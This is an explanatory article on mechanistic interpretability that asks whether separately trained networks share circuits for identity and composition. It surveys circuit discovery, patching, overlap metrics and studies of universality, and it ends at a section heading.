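# Do neural networks share universal circuits for identity and composition?

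## What would a universal circuit for identity or composition be?

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks learn similar internal machinery. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a network produce its answers. Identity and composition are natural test cases for the hypothesis because they are so simple and widely useful. If separately trained networks share any small pieces of machinery, one would expect them to share these. Identity means leaving a thing unchanged, and composition means doing one thing after another. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things map to one another, builds on just these two operations.

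"Identity" and "composition" each have at least three meanings in this literature, and under some of them even an untrained network passes the test.

### Networks, circuits and patching

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The simplest form, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. Two runs with different seeds start with different weights, and nothing in the procedure forces them to end with the same ones.

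Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from it and add to it: attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks, which work on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream as a sum. For a transformer with two layers, and leaving out some rescaling, it comes to

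h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

where h₀ is the vector for the input token and each other term is what the attention heads or the MLP block of that layer contributed. Components only ever add. Whatever an early head writes therefore stays available to every later component unless something actively deletes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

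Because the contributions are summed, researchers can draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output can reach another, even across several layers. A circuit is a small part of this graph that carries out a particular behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a definition of this kind. Some researchers use finer nodes, either single units or features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for some property of the input, such as a curve in an image.

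Researchers test which parts of a network matter by intervening on them. In activation patching, they run the network on one input, record an activation (the value an internal part takes on that input), and write it over the corresponding activation during a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with three runs. In the first two, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If the answer stays at Rome, the result is harder to interpret. The information may have been elsewhere, but Barez and colleagues also note that many behaviours run through several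 redundant pathways, so a single patch can leave the answer unchanged even when the patched part contributes. In practice, researchers repeat the experiment over many layers, positions and pairs of sentences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

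### A category in one example

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests language models on linked facts, such as that Taq-i Kisra is a landmark in Iraq and that the capital of Iraq is Baghdad. Facts like these nearly form a category. Its objects are the set of landmarks, the set of countries and the set of cities. An arrow f takes each landmark to its country, and an arrow g takes each country to its capital. Since f ends where g begins, the category must also contain their composite, a single arrow from landmarks to cities. Mathematicians write it g∘f, or g(f(x)) when they apply it to a particular x. Perrone (2019), in *Notes on Category Theory*, suggests reading g∘f as "g after f", because the arrow on the right acts first. Each object also needs an identity arrow. The one for countries takes each country to itself.

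Two laws complete the definition. Under the identity law, composing an arrow with an identity arrow changes nothing:

f∘id = f and id∘f = f

Finding a landmark's country and then leaving the country as it is amounts to finding the country. Associativity concerns three arrows in a row. Add an arrow h that takes each city to the number of letters in its name, so that Baghdad goes to 7. One could merge f and g into a table from landmarks to capitals, and count letters afterwards. Or one could merge g and h into a table from countries to the length of the capital's name, and consult it once one knows the landmark's country. Taq-i Kisra goes to 7 either way, which is to say that

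h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f

The two groupings are equal as arrows, but a network that stored the landmark-to-capital table would hold different weights from one that stored the country-to-length table. Category theory is designed to leave out this difference. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Category theory* compares a category to a program's interface, which shows what goes in, what comes out and how programs combine, but hides the insides. A circuit corresponds to those hidden insides. Universality is a claim about how circuits are built, but the laws can only determine what a circuit for identity or composition must do.

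### Three meanings of identity

The identity arrow of a category takes one thing and returns the same thing. The counterpart in a network is copying, for example when an attention head picks up a name early in a text and makes that name more likely as the next word.

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into another member. One member, the identity element, changes nothing when combined with any other, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The identity element for addition is 0, which is a number, whereas the identity map is an operation on numbers. Adding 0 is an identity map, but a network that receives 0 as an input has to learn this, and it may treat 0 like any other number.

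The sameness relation is the judgement of whether two items are equal. It takes two items and returns yes or no, so its inputs and outputs differ from those of copying. It is also not one of the operations that make up a category, although Perrone shows how to build a category from a relation like "has the same shape as". The objects are shapes, and there is one arrow from x to y whenever x and y match. Every shape matches itself, which gives the identity arrows, and if x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z, which gives the composites. But testing whether x matches y means determining whether an arrow exists between them, and no arrow in that category performs this test.

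Sameness still matters here because interpretability researchers study it under the name "identity." In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on "identity rules," which are sequences of arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB. The model saw two finished sequences and had to complete a new one. To complete an ABA sequence, a model has to notice that the first and last tokens match in the examples, then copy the first token of the new sequence to its end. The task requires both recognizing sameness and copying, so success alone doesn't show that a model has a separate circuit for either.

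### Three meanings of composition

Any network with more than one layer composes functions in the mathematical sense, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. This comes from the network's design, so it would be true even with random weights.

Learned components can also feed into one another, which is what transformer researchers usually mean by "composition". In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer reads a stream that holds the original input plus whatever the first layer added. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) keeps those two terms separate and multiplies everything out, which turns the network's output into a sum over paths, some through a single head and some through one head and then another. Whether a path through two heads matters depends on the weights. Each head reads and writes only a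 small part of the stream (Elhage and colleagues give a typical range of a tenth to a hundredth of its dimensions), so the first head can easily write to a part that the second doesn't read.

Two attention heads can compose in three ways, because the earlier head's output can enter the later head's query, key or value. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a query at its current position with keys at the positions it can see, then moves a value from there. Only composition through the value looks much like composition in category theory. If one head moves something from position 3 to position 7, and a later head moves it on from 7 to 12, the pair acts like a single head that moves it from 3 to 12. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends, and it does not reduce to a single movement in this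 way. Virtual attention heads played little part in the small two-layer models they analyzed, which relied on a different kind of head composition.

Finally, "composition" can describe a question, such as what the capital is of the country where Taq-i Kisra stands. A model might first identify the country as Iraq and then name Baghdad, or it might associate the landmark directly with the city, with the same answer either way. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both kinds of processing.

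### Groups as categories

In one family of tasks, a network performs categorical composition literally. For example, a dial with 113 positions can be turned by any number of steps from 0 to 112. A turn of 50 followed by a turn of 80 equals a turn of 17, because 130 steps is one full circle and 17 more. A turn of 0 does nothing, and a turn of 63 undoes a turn of 50. The turns form a group, called addition modulo 113. They also form a category whose only object is the dial and whose arrows are the turns. Because there is only one object, every arrow starts and ends there, so any two arrows compose. The same construction works for all groups. *Category theory for scientists (Old version)* (2013) describes a group as a category with one object in which every arrow has an inverse.

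Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take an ordered pair of group members, a and b, and output their product ab. Each training example is one composition in a one-object category. Their main network worked with the 120 ways of rearranging five things, where the order of a and b matters. A network that gets all 14,400 pairs right has reproduced the category's entire composition table. Its answers then satisfy the identity and associativity laws, because both are properties of the table. Checking the answers against these laws therefore can't show which circuit produced them.

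This task still differs from the landmark task. A model that goes from Taq-i Kisra to Baghdad starts with a landmark and has to apply two arrows to it. A network trained on a group takes two arrows as inputs and has to output a third. A circuit that does one of these jobs would not obviously help with the other, so even if networks shared a circuit for group multiplication, that would not show that they share one for chaining facts.

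### The trivial part of the question

All transformers share a way of composing and a way of copying, but this is uninteresting because the architecture provides both before training begins. Their layers run in sequence, which is composition. Each layer also has a skip connection, which adds the output of the layer's components to its input. If those components output zero, the layer returns exactly what it received, so the skip connection is an identity map. In the sum for h₂ above, the input h₀ is still present as the first term after two layers.

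The question is informative only for circuits that training has produced, so a candidate should be one that an untrained network of the same design would not contain. This rules out skip connections but would allow a head that reliably copies names from one position to another, because the head's weights started out random and could have ended up doing something else.

A universal circuit must also be similar across networks. If two networks both answer a question correctly, each has some circuit for it, however messy, but the two circuits may not be alike.

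### The universality hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four had nearly identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues paired each unit with the unit in another network whose activity correlated with it most closely over a large set of images. They could not match units by position, because shuffling the units of a layer along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Correlations ranged from about 0.3 for the worst pairs to nearly 1 for the best, and agreement was closest in the first layer. They concluded that the networks share a core of features, and that each also learns rarer ones that the others lack.

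The hypothesis took its present form in *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), as the last of three claims labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This goes further than Li and colleagues did, since it covers the wiring as well as the features. Olah and colleagues also saw a weakness in correlations as evidence, because different detectors, such as one for fur texture and one for dogs' bodies, would be active on many of the same images. They wanted a demonstration that the same features form over several layers of several models, and that the same weights connect them in each, but they did not have one. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four well-known families of image model, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

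Much research strategy depends on whether circuits are universal. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argues that if they are, understanding one model helps us understand others. He also distinguishes universality, which is repetition across networks, from motifs, which are small patterns of wiring that appear in many circuits within one network.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, the claim that all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the claim that models follow shared principles but implement them in circuits that differ more or less arbitrarily. They found evidence in their own networks for the weak form and against the strong one. Barez and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, using weak universality for shared algorithms and strong universality for shared internal representations, but they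 reach a similar conclusion about the field as of November 2026. They find support for weak universality in recurring features and circuits. They find less support for strong universality, because the evidence for it is mostly similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

For copying, the strong form predicts that two transformers trained with the same recipe but different seeds will end up with matching circuits, including the copying heads and the components that feed them. Under the weak form, both might copy by the same principle, using heads that raise the probability of whatever token they attend to, but one might have two such heads in its early layers and the other five near the end. For chained facts, the strong form predicts that similarly trained models will all get from Taq-i Kisra to Baghdad through the same intermediate steps, using corresponding components. If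 one model went through Iraq and another had only a direct association, they would differ in method as well as wiring. That would count against even the weak form for that task, unless some common principle determined which method a model uses.

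## When do two circuits count as the same?

Both forms of universality depend on a judgement that two circuits match, and researchers judge this in several ways. From the loosest criterion to the strictest, two circuits might share

1. outputs: they give the same answer to every input;
2. intermediate values: they also reach the answer through the same steps;
3. activations: a researcher can patch an activation from one circuit into the other, and the computation continues correctly;
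4. components and connections: they consist of the same attention heads, MLP blocks or units, with the same edges between them;
5. weights: the numbers themselves agree.

The order is only rough, since one attention head can belong to two circuits and carry different information in each.

The exclusive-or function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, illustrates the looser criteria. A network can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". When both inputs are 1, both routes return 0, but the first produces two intermediate 1s ("A or B" and "A and B" are both true) and the second produces two intermediate 0s. Two networks could also follow the same route but store the intermediate values differently, for example as 0 and 5 in one and −2 and 2 in the other. Patching values from one network into the other would then fail unless someone translated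 them first.

### Weights are too strict

A layer of hidden units passes on a sum with one term per unit:

a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Here x is the input, w and b are a unit's input weights and offset, σ is the nonlinear function, and a holds the unit's output weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Ten units, for example, can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the sum. This is why Li and colleagues could not match the units of their image classifiers by position.

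If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 3x − 1) and passes on four times the result is equivalent to one that computes max(0, 6x − 2) and passes on twice the result. With x = 1, both pass on 8. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free scale for every hidden unit, in addition to the possible orderings of the units. Reordering preserves the output for any σ, but this rescaling doesn't preserve it for S-shaped functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

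A transformer's weights can be changed in even more ways without affecting its output. A layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, so their order is arbitrary. Where a head attends depends on its queries and keys only through their dot products, so multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix has no effect if the key weights are changed to cancel it. The same applies to the weights that read and write values. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes these changes and notes that some ways of encoding token positions restrict them.

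Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have very different weights, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes. Researchers who want to compare weights first align the networks by searching for the reordering or matrix that brings them closest together. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) sorts the changes permitted in alignment into a hierarchy, from plain reordering up to any invertible matrix. Alignment removes only differences that have no effect on the function. If the weights still differ afterwards, the two circuits may or may not work in the same way.

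### Outputs are too loose

A network can contain several circuits that each compute the same behavior, so there may be no single correct circuit to look for in other networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or, then ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. In one such network, 85 different circuits computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activations. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations.

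They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that could carry each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each placement by patching those units and checking whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicts. The success rate is called interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms achieved a perfect score in the same network, with 159 different placements between them, so even a perfect score did not single out one algorithm.

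When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one. These are toy networks, and nobody can run an exhaustive count on a language model. Still, if two networks each contain dozens of workable circuits, a researcher who finds a different one in each hasn't ruled out that the networks share others.

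### Searching for circuits and measuring overlap

In larger networks, researchers rely on search algorithms such as ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). ACDC needs pairs of prompts, a clean one that produces the behavior and a corrupted one that lacks whatever triggers it. The search starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, the algorithm patches in the activation from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model's output less accurately.

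Attribution methods are faster because they score every edge or component at once. They use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an activation changes, to estimate the effect of patching each one, and they keep those with the highest scores. Other methods train an on/off switch for each edge.

The usual measure of structural overlap between two circuits is intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. If one circuit has five edges, another has six, and three appear in both, there are eight distinct edges and the overlap is 3/8, or 0.375. The score ranges from 0 for circuits that share no edges to 1 for identical circuits.

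Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed that two circuits for the same task in a single network can overlap by only 4.1%. They studied GPT-2, an early language model, on indirect object identification, where a model has to finish a sentence like "Ann and Tom went out, and Ann gave the keys to" with the name Tom. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each preferred the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges. Random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 2%, since GPT-2's graph has roughly 32,500 edges.

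Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique circuit, and their pair of circuits is good evidence for that. However, the circuits from 20 searches with the penalty all shared 11 edges, whereas 20 random sets of the same size would almost never share even one. Those 11 edges alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Circuits with a very low overlap score can therefore still share a few edges that account for much of the accuracy, even if the model can do without any single one of them.

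### Seventy-five circuits for copying

If two circuits in one network differ, one can test whether the difference matters by running each under the conditions in which the other was found. The most thorough study of this kind is *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which used a literal copying task. A prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The rule does not depend on the words, so the researchers could vary them without changing the task.

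They sorted lower-case words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, matching the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, mixed all four bands in their natural proportions. For each condition, they generated three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. This produced 75 circuits. Every circuit did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing it from the model reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

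The circuits looked specialized in structure, since two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands in all five models. The gap was small, from 0.013 to 0.032, but statistically reliable. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. So even circuits found for the same behavior, in the same model, with the same kind of words, shared well under half of their combined edges on average.

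The transfer tests, however, showed that edges found in only one band also helped on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. In the smallest model, the figure was 81%. Random edges helped very little. About nine in ten of the band-specific edges did not reappear in either of the other two draws from the same band, which suggests that they are mostly artifacts of the search.

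Shared edges recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy, but only under a loose definition of "shared." In the largest model, edges found in all five conditions recovered 14% of that accuracy. Adding edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model but the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched the residual stream from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched-in prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

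Whole circuits transferred unevenly in the largest model. Those from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but those from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the others' edges. Band-specific edges also kept a small accuracy advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029, on their own band. This advantage vanished when the researchers replaced disabled activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, but that method also cut the larger models' accuracy to nearly zero, leaving little room for any advantage to appear. A partial repeat with subject–verb agreement gave the same broad result, with 94% to 99% of the benefit carrying over between bands.

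To check that their tests could detect a difference, they also built a case in which one existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of the ten, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying rule and disabling MLP blocks damaged only the memorized one, so the two rules clearly used different parts. The same search and transfer tests detected this in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

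The study also found a problem with a common way of testing circuits, which leaves all of a component's outgoing connections active if any one of them belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which leaves only the selected connections active. For the connections shared by all five conditions, accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Much of a circuit's accuracy in a source-level test may therefore come from connections outside the circuit.

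### The search method can matter more than the task

All 75 copying circuits came from one algorithm, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two attribution methods on six tasks in five models. EAP-IG takes the change in a component's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts and multiplies it by the gradient, averaged over steps between the two prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with a relevance score that it passes back layer by layer. Each task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top tenth for at least half of 1,000 prompts.

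The circuits that the two methods found for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Judged by overlap alone, two circuits for the same task would seem less alike than circuits for different tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. Part of the reason is that EAP-IG favors MLP blocks, which made up more than 93% of its circuits in two of the models, and circuits built mostly from the same few blocks will overlap whatever the task.

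How much two circuits overlap also depends on the size of the parts being compared. Under EAP-IG, the task circuit typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for an individual prompt when the parts were whole heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single MLP units. Anyone claiming that a circuit recurs across prompts or networks therefore has to specify both the method and the size of the parts.

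### When circuits fail to transfer

Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked different and worked alike. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found many that did not work alike, even though they came from versions of a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and compared pairs of variants in three language models. They measured faithfulness with the formula

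(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one, and "nothing" is the model with every part of the circuit graph disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. The largest reported losses came from a task in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs of copying variants transferred in both directions, which fits the Pythia results.

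Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the loss exceeded the noise from sampling test prompts. This threshold doesn't account for variation between runs of the search, so some of the one-way failures could be due to chance. Repeated searches in the Pythia study gave circuits that performed almost identically, which makes this less worrying, but only for copying. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because the circuit that transfers may contain everything the other one needs, or the two may be separate mechanisms that partly overlap.

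Structural overlap would have been a poor substitute for the transfer test here. Median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55). It was lower only for the seven pairs that failed in both directions (0.45).

A circuit can be faithful to a whole dataset and still consist of two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic questions and box questions in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than that of the circuits found on each task separately. Yet the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Nearly all of the combined circuit's edges came from those two. Matching circuits for a broad task in two networks could therefore hide differences in how each network divides the task.

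### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Transfer tests work within one network, but one cannot simply run a circuit from one model in another, because the models' parts have no fixed correspondence and their activations may encode information differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a comparison that avoids this problem. They define an interpretation as a description of the algorithm a network follows, and an implementation as any network that follows that algorithm. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. This definition compares whole families of circuits, so it allows for many circuits that implement the same algorithm.

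Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva use samples. For each of two networks, they make variants by altering components that lie outside its known circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then compare hidden activations, by measuring how well a linear formula can predict one network's activations from the other's, and the reverse. The question is whether a variant resembles another variant of its own network more closely than it resembles a variant of the other network. If the two networks follow the same algorithm, the answer should come out yes about half the time. If they follow different ones, it should nearly always be yes. With p₁ and p₂ as the rates of "yes" starting from each network, the score, which they call congruity, is

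1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Two rates of one half give a congruity of 1, and two rates of 1 give a congruity of 0.

They checked the congruity score on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting and counting. All 600 networks solved the task at least 96% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have been enough to distinguish the algorithms.

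In trained language models, the evidence is less clear. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for indirect object identification and that Pythia models share another. Congruity scores fit this grouping, averaging 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. But the families also differ in training data and design, and either could make their activations differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. A few cross-family pairs also scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

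They also prove two bounds that relate the distance between interpretations, D, to the distance between activations, d. Leaving out some smaller terms, these are

(d − s) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + s

Here s is the total slack due to differences in the networks' outputs and imperfect summaries of their activations. L measures how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes slightly. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. The lower bound means that if activations differ greatly and s and L are small, the algorithms must differ. The upper bound is useful only when the κ terms are small. If an interpretation is so vague that very different circuits satisfy it, its κ is large, and similar activations guarantee little about whether the algorithms are similar.

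Whether two circuits count as the same therefore depends on how detailed the interpretation is. All networks with the same outputs fit an interpretation that describes a single step from input to output, but almost none of them fit one that describes an exact circuit. The procedure also requires a circuit to start from, because someone has to decide which components are safe to alter, so some of the uncertainty of circuit discovery carries over.

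### Evidence for and against universality

Equal accuracy supports neither form of universality. Measuring the overlap between two networks' circuits requires first deciding which head in one network corresponds to which head in the other. Low overlap refutes the strong form only if it is clearly lower than the overlap between repeated searches in one network. For copying in the largest Pythia model, that baseline is 0.385, so an overlap of 0.35 between two seeds would be nearly uninformative. High overlap also needs a baseline, which is the overlap that the same method gives for unrelated tasks. Without it, a score of 0.56 could reflect the method's tendency to select MLP blocks.

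Interventions are more informative. The best evidence against a shared mechanism is that transfer fails in both directions, provided that the results of repeated searches under the same condition do transfer and that the test has succeeded on a case with a known answer. To patch activations from one network into another, a researcher first has to translate them, so a failure may only mean that the translation was poor. Success can also mislead. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, one can match almost any network to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Success with a simple translation, such as a linear one, is therefore more convincing.

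A high congruity score would support weak universality, since it indicates a common algorithm while allowing the components to differ. To support strong universality, the networks must also have corresponding components that are connected in the same way, and interventions must show that these components do the same job. Because one network can contain many workable circuits, testing for strong universality also requires searching each network repeatedly and comparing the parts that recur.

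## How often do circuits of any kind recur across models?

The significance of a shared circuit for copying or composition depends on how often circuits recur across models in general. No single figure summarizes this, because researchers have variously compared individual MLP units, attention heads, features and, less often, whole circuits. Broadly, the same kinds of component appear in many models, but their number, position and connections vary. It would therefore be fairly ordinary to find heads that copy in several models, but unusual to find the same number of them in corresponding places with the same connections.

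Shared features are weaker evidence of universality than shared circuits. Two networks might each have a unit that is active on days of the week, but compute its activation from different inputs and use it for different purposes. Comparing activations alone would not reveal these differences. To show that a circuit is shared, researchers have to trace the connections or intervene on them.

### Curve detectors and other early examples

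Olah and colleagues saw a shared feature, curve detectors, in several image models. Later articles in the same series tried to extend the claim from features to circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that those articles found some well-understood families of units in networks of different architectures, and that the same circuits appear to implement them.

Researchers often took universality in language models for granted. The same paper gives the example of "previous token" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and were widely thought to form in many transformers. It also notes that matching attention patterns are not quite the same as matching features. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what the head does with the information from them.

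Researchers chose these examples from components they already understood, so the examples can't show how often circuits recur. Measuring that rate requires checking every component, including those nobody can interpret.

### Separately trained copies of one model

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, checked every MLP unit, or neuron, in a version of GPT-2 medium. They compared it with four others that had the same architecture and training data but different seeds. They chose this comparison because it should be the most favorable to universality. Like Li and colleagues, they matched each unit with the most closely correlated unit in each other model, in this case over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, some high correlations would arise by chance, so they repeated the search after mixing the units of each layer together at random.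 They then calculated

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match − best match after mixing)

and counted a unit as universal if the result exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units did, or a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and, to their surprise, 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

The universal units were also unusual because they were inactive most of the time but occasionally very active, and because they usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma in the previous position or to medical text. Gurnee and colleagues also studied how units affect the rest of the network. They found units that raise or lower the probability of a whole set of tokens, such as years, and units that effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token. These are very simple circuits, so this part of the study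 goes beyond shared features.

The exact percentage means little, because there is no principled reason to set the threshold at 0.5. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. At the last point, 5.71% of units were universal with a threshold of 0.5, 11.33% with 0.4, and 2.41% with 0.6. These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers compared models in pairs and did not require a high average over all the other models.

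Their main addition was to follow the units through training. The share that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They also found that disabling the universal units changed the model's predictions far more than disabling the others. However, the paper describes the comparison group as all the other units, which would be about 94% of the total. It is hard to believe that a model could lose so many units with little effect, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

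Attention heads match across models better than single units do, at least in where they attend. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small language model from scratch, using 50 different seeds for each design (five for the largest, which had 12 layers). For each head in one model, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another model, scoring identical patterns as 1. In a model with eight layers, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Scores in the middle layers dropped further in models with more layers.

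Even two unrelated heads would score above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. A score of 0.70 is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. The first token may also help explain why the scores fell as prompts grew longer, since it makes up a smaller part of the pattern in a longer prompt.

The rate also depends on how the models are trained. Bali and colleagues repeated their experiments with a form of weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. Heads in the deeper models then matched much better across seeds, although the models' performance hardly changed. If this holds for larger models, strong universality could be closer to true under one training recipe than under another that produces equally good models. The residual stream scored higher than the heads for similarity across seeds, but the scores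 are not directly comparable because Bali and colleagues used a different measure for each.

None of these comparisons traces a whole circuit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) does so for three transformers trained on a retrieval task, each with 12 layers and one head per layer. The author worked out the circuits by hand from the attention patterns and tested them by disabling parts of the network. In all three, the first relevant head connected the two tokens of each input pair, so that later heads could use the first token to look up the second. The rest of the circuits differed greatly, though all three used four heads when three would have been enough. The sample is only three small networks, but it clearly shows that models with the same design and task can share one step of a circuit and differ in the rest.

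### Models of different sizes

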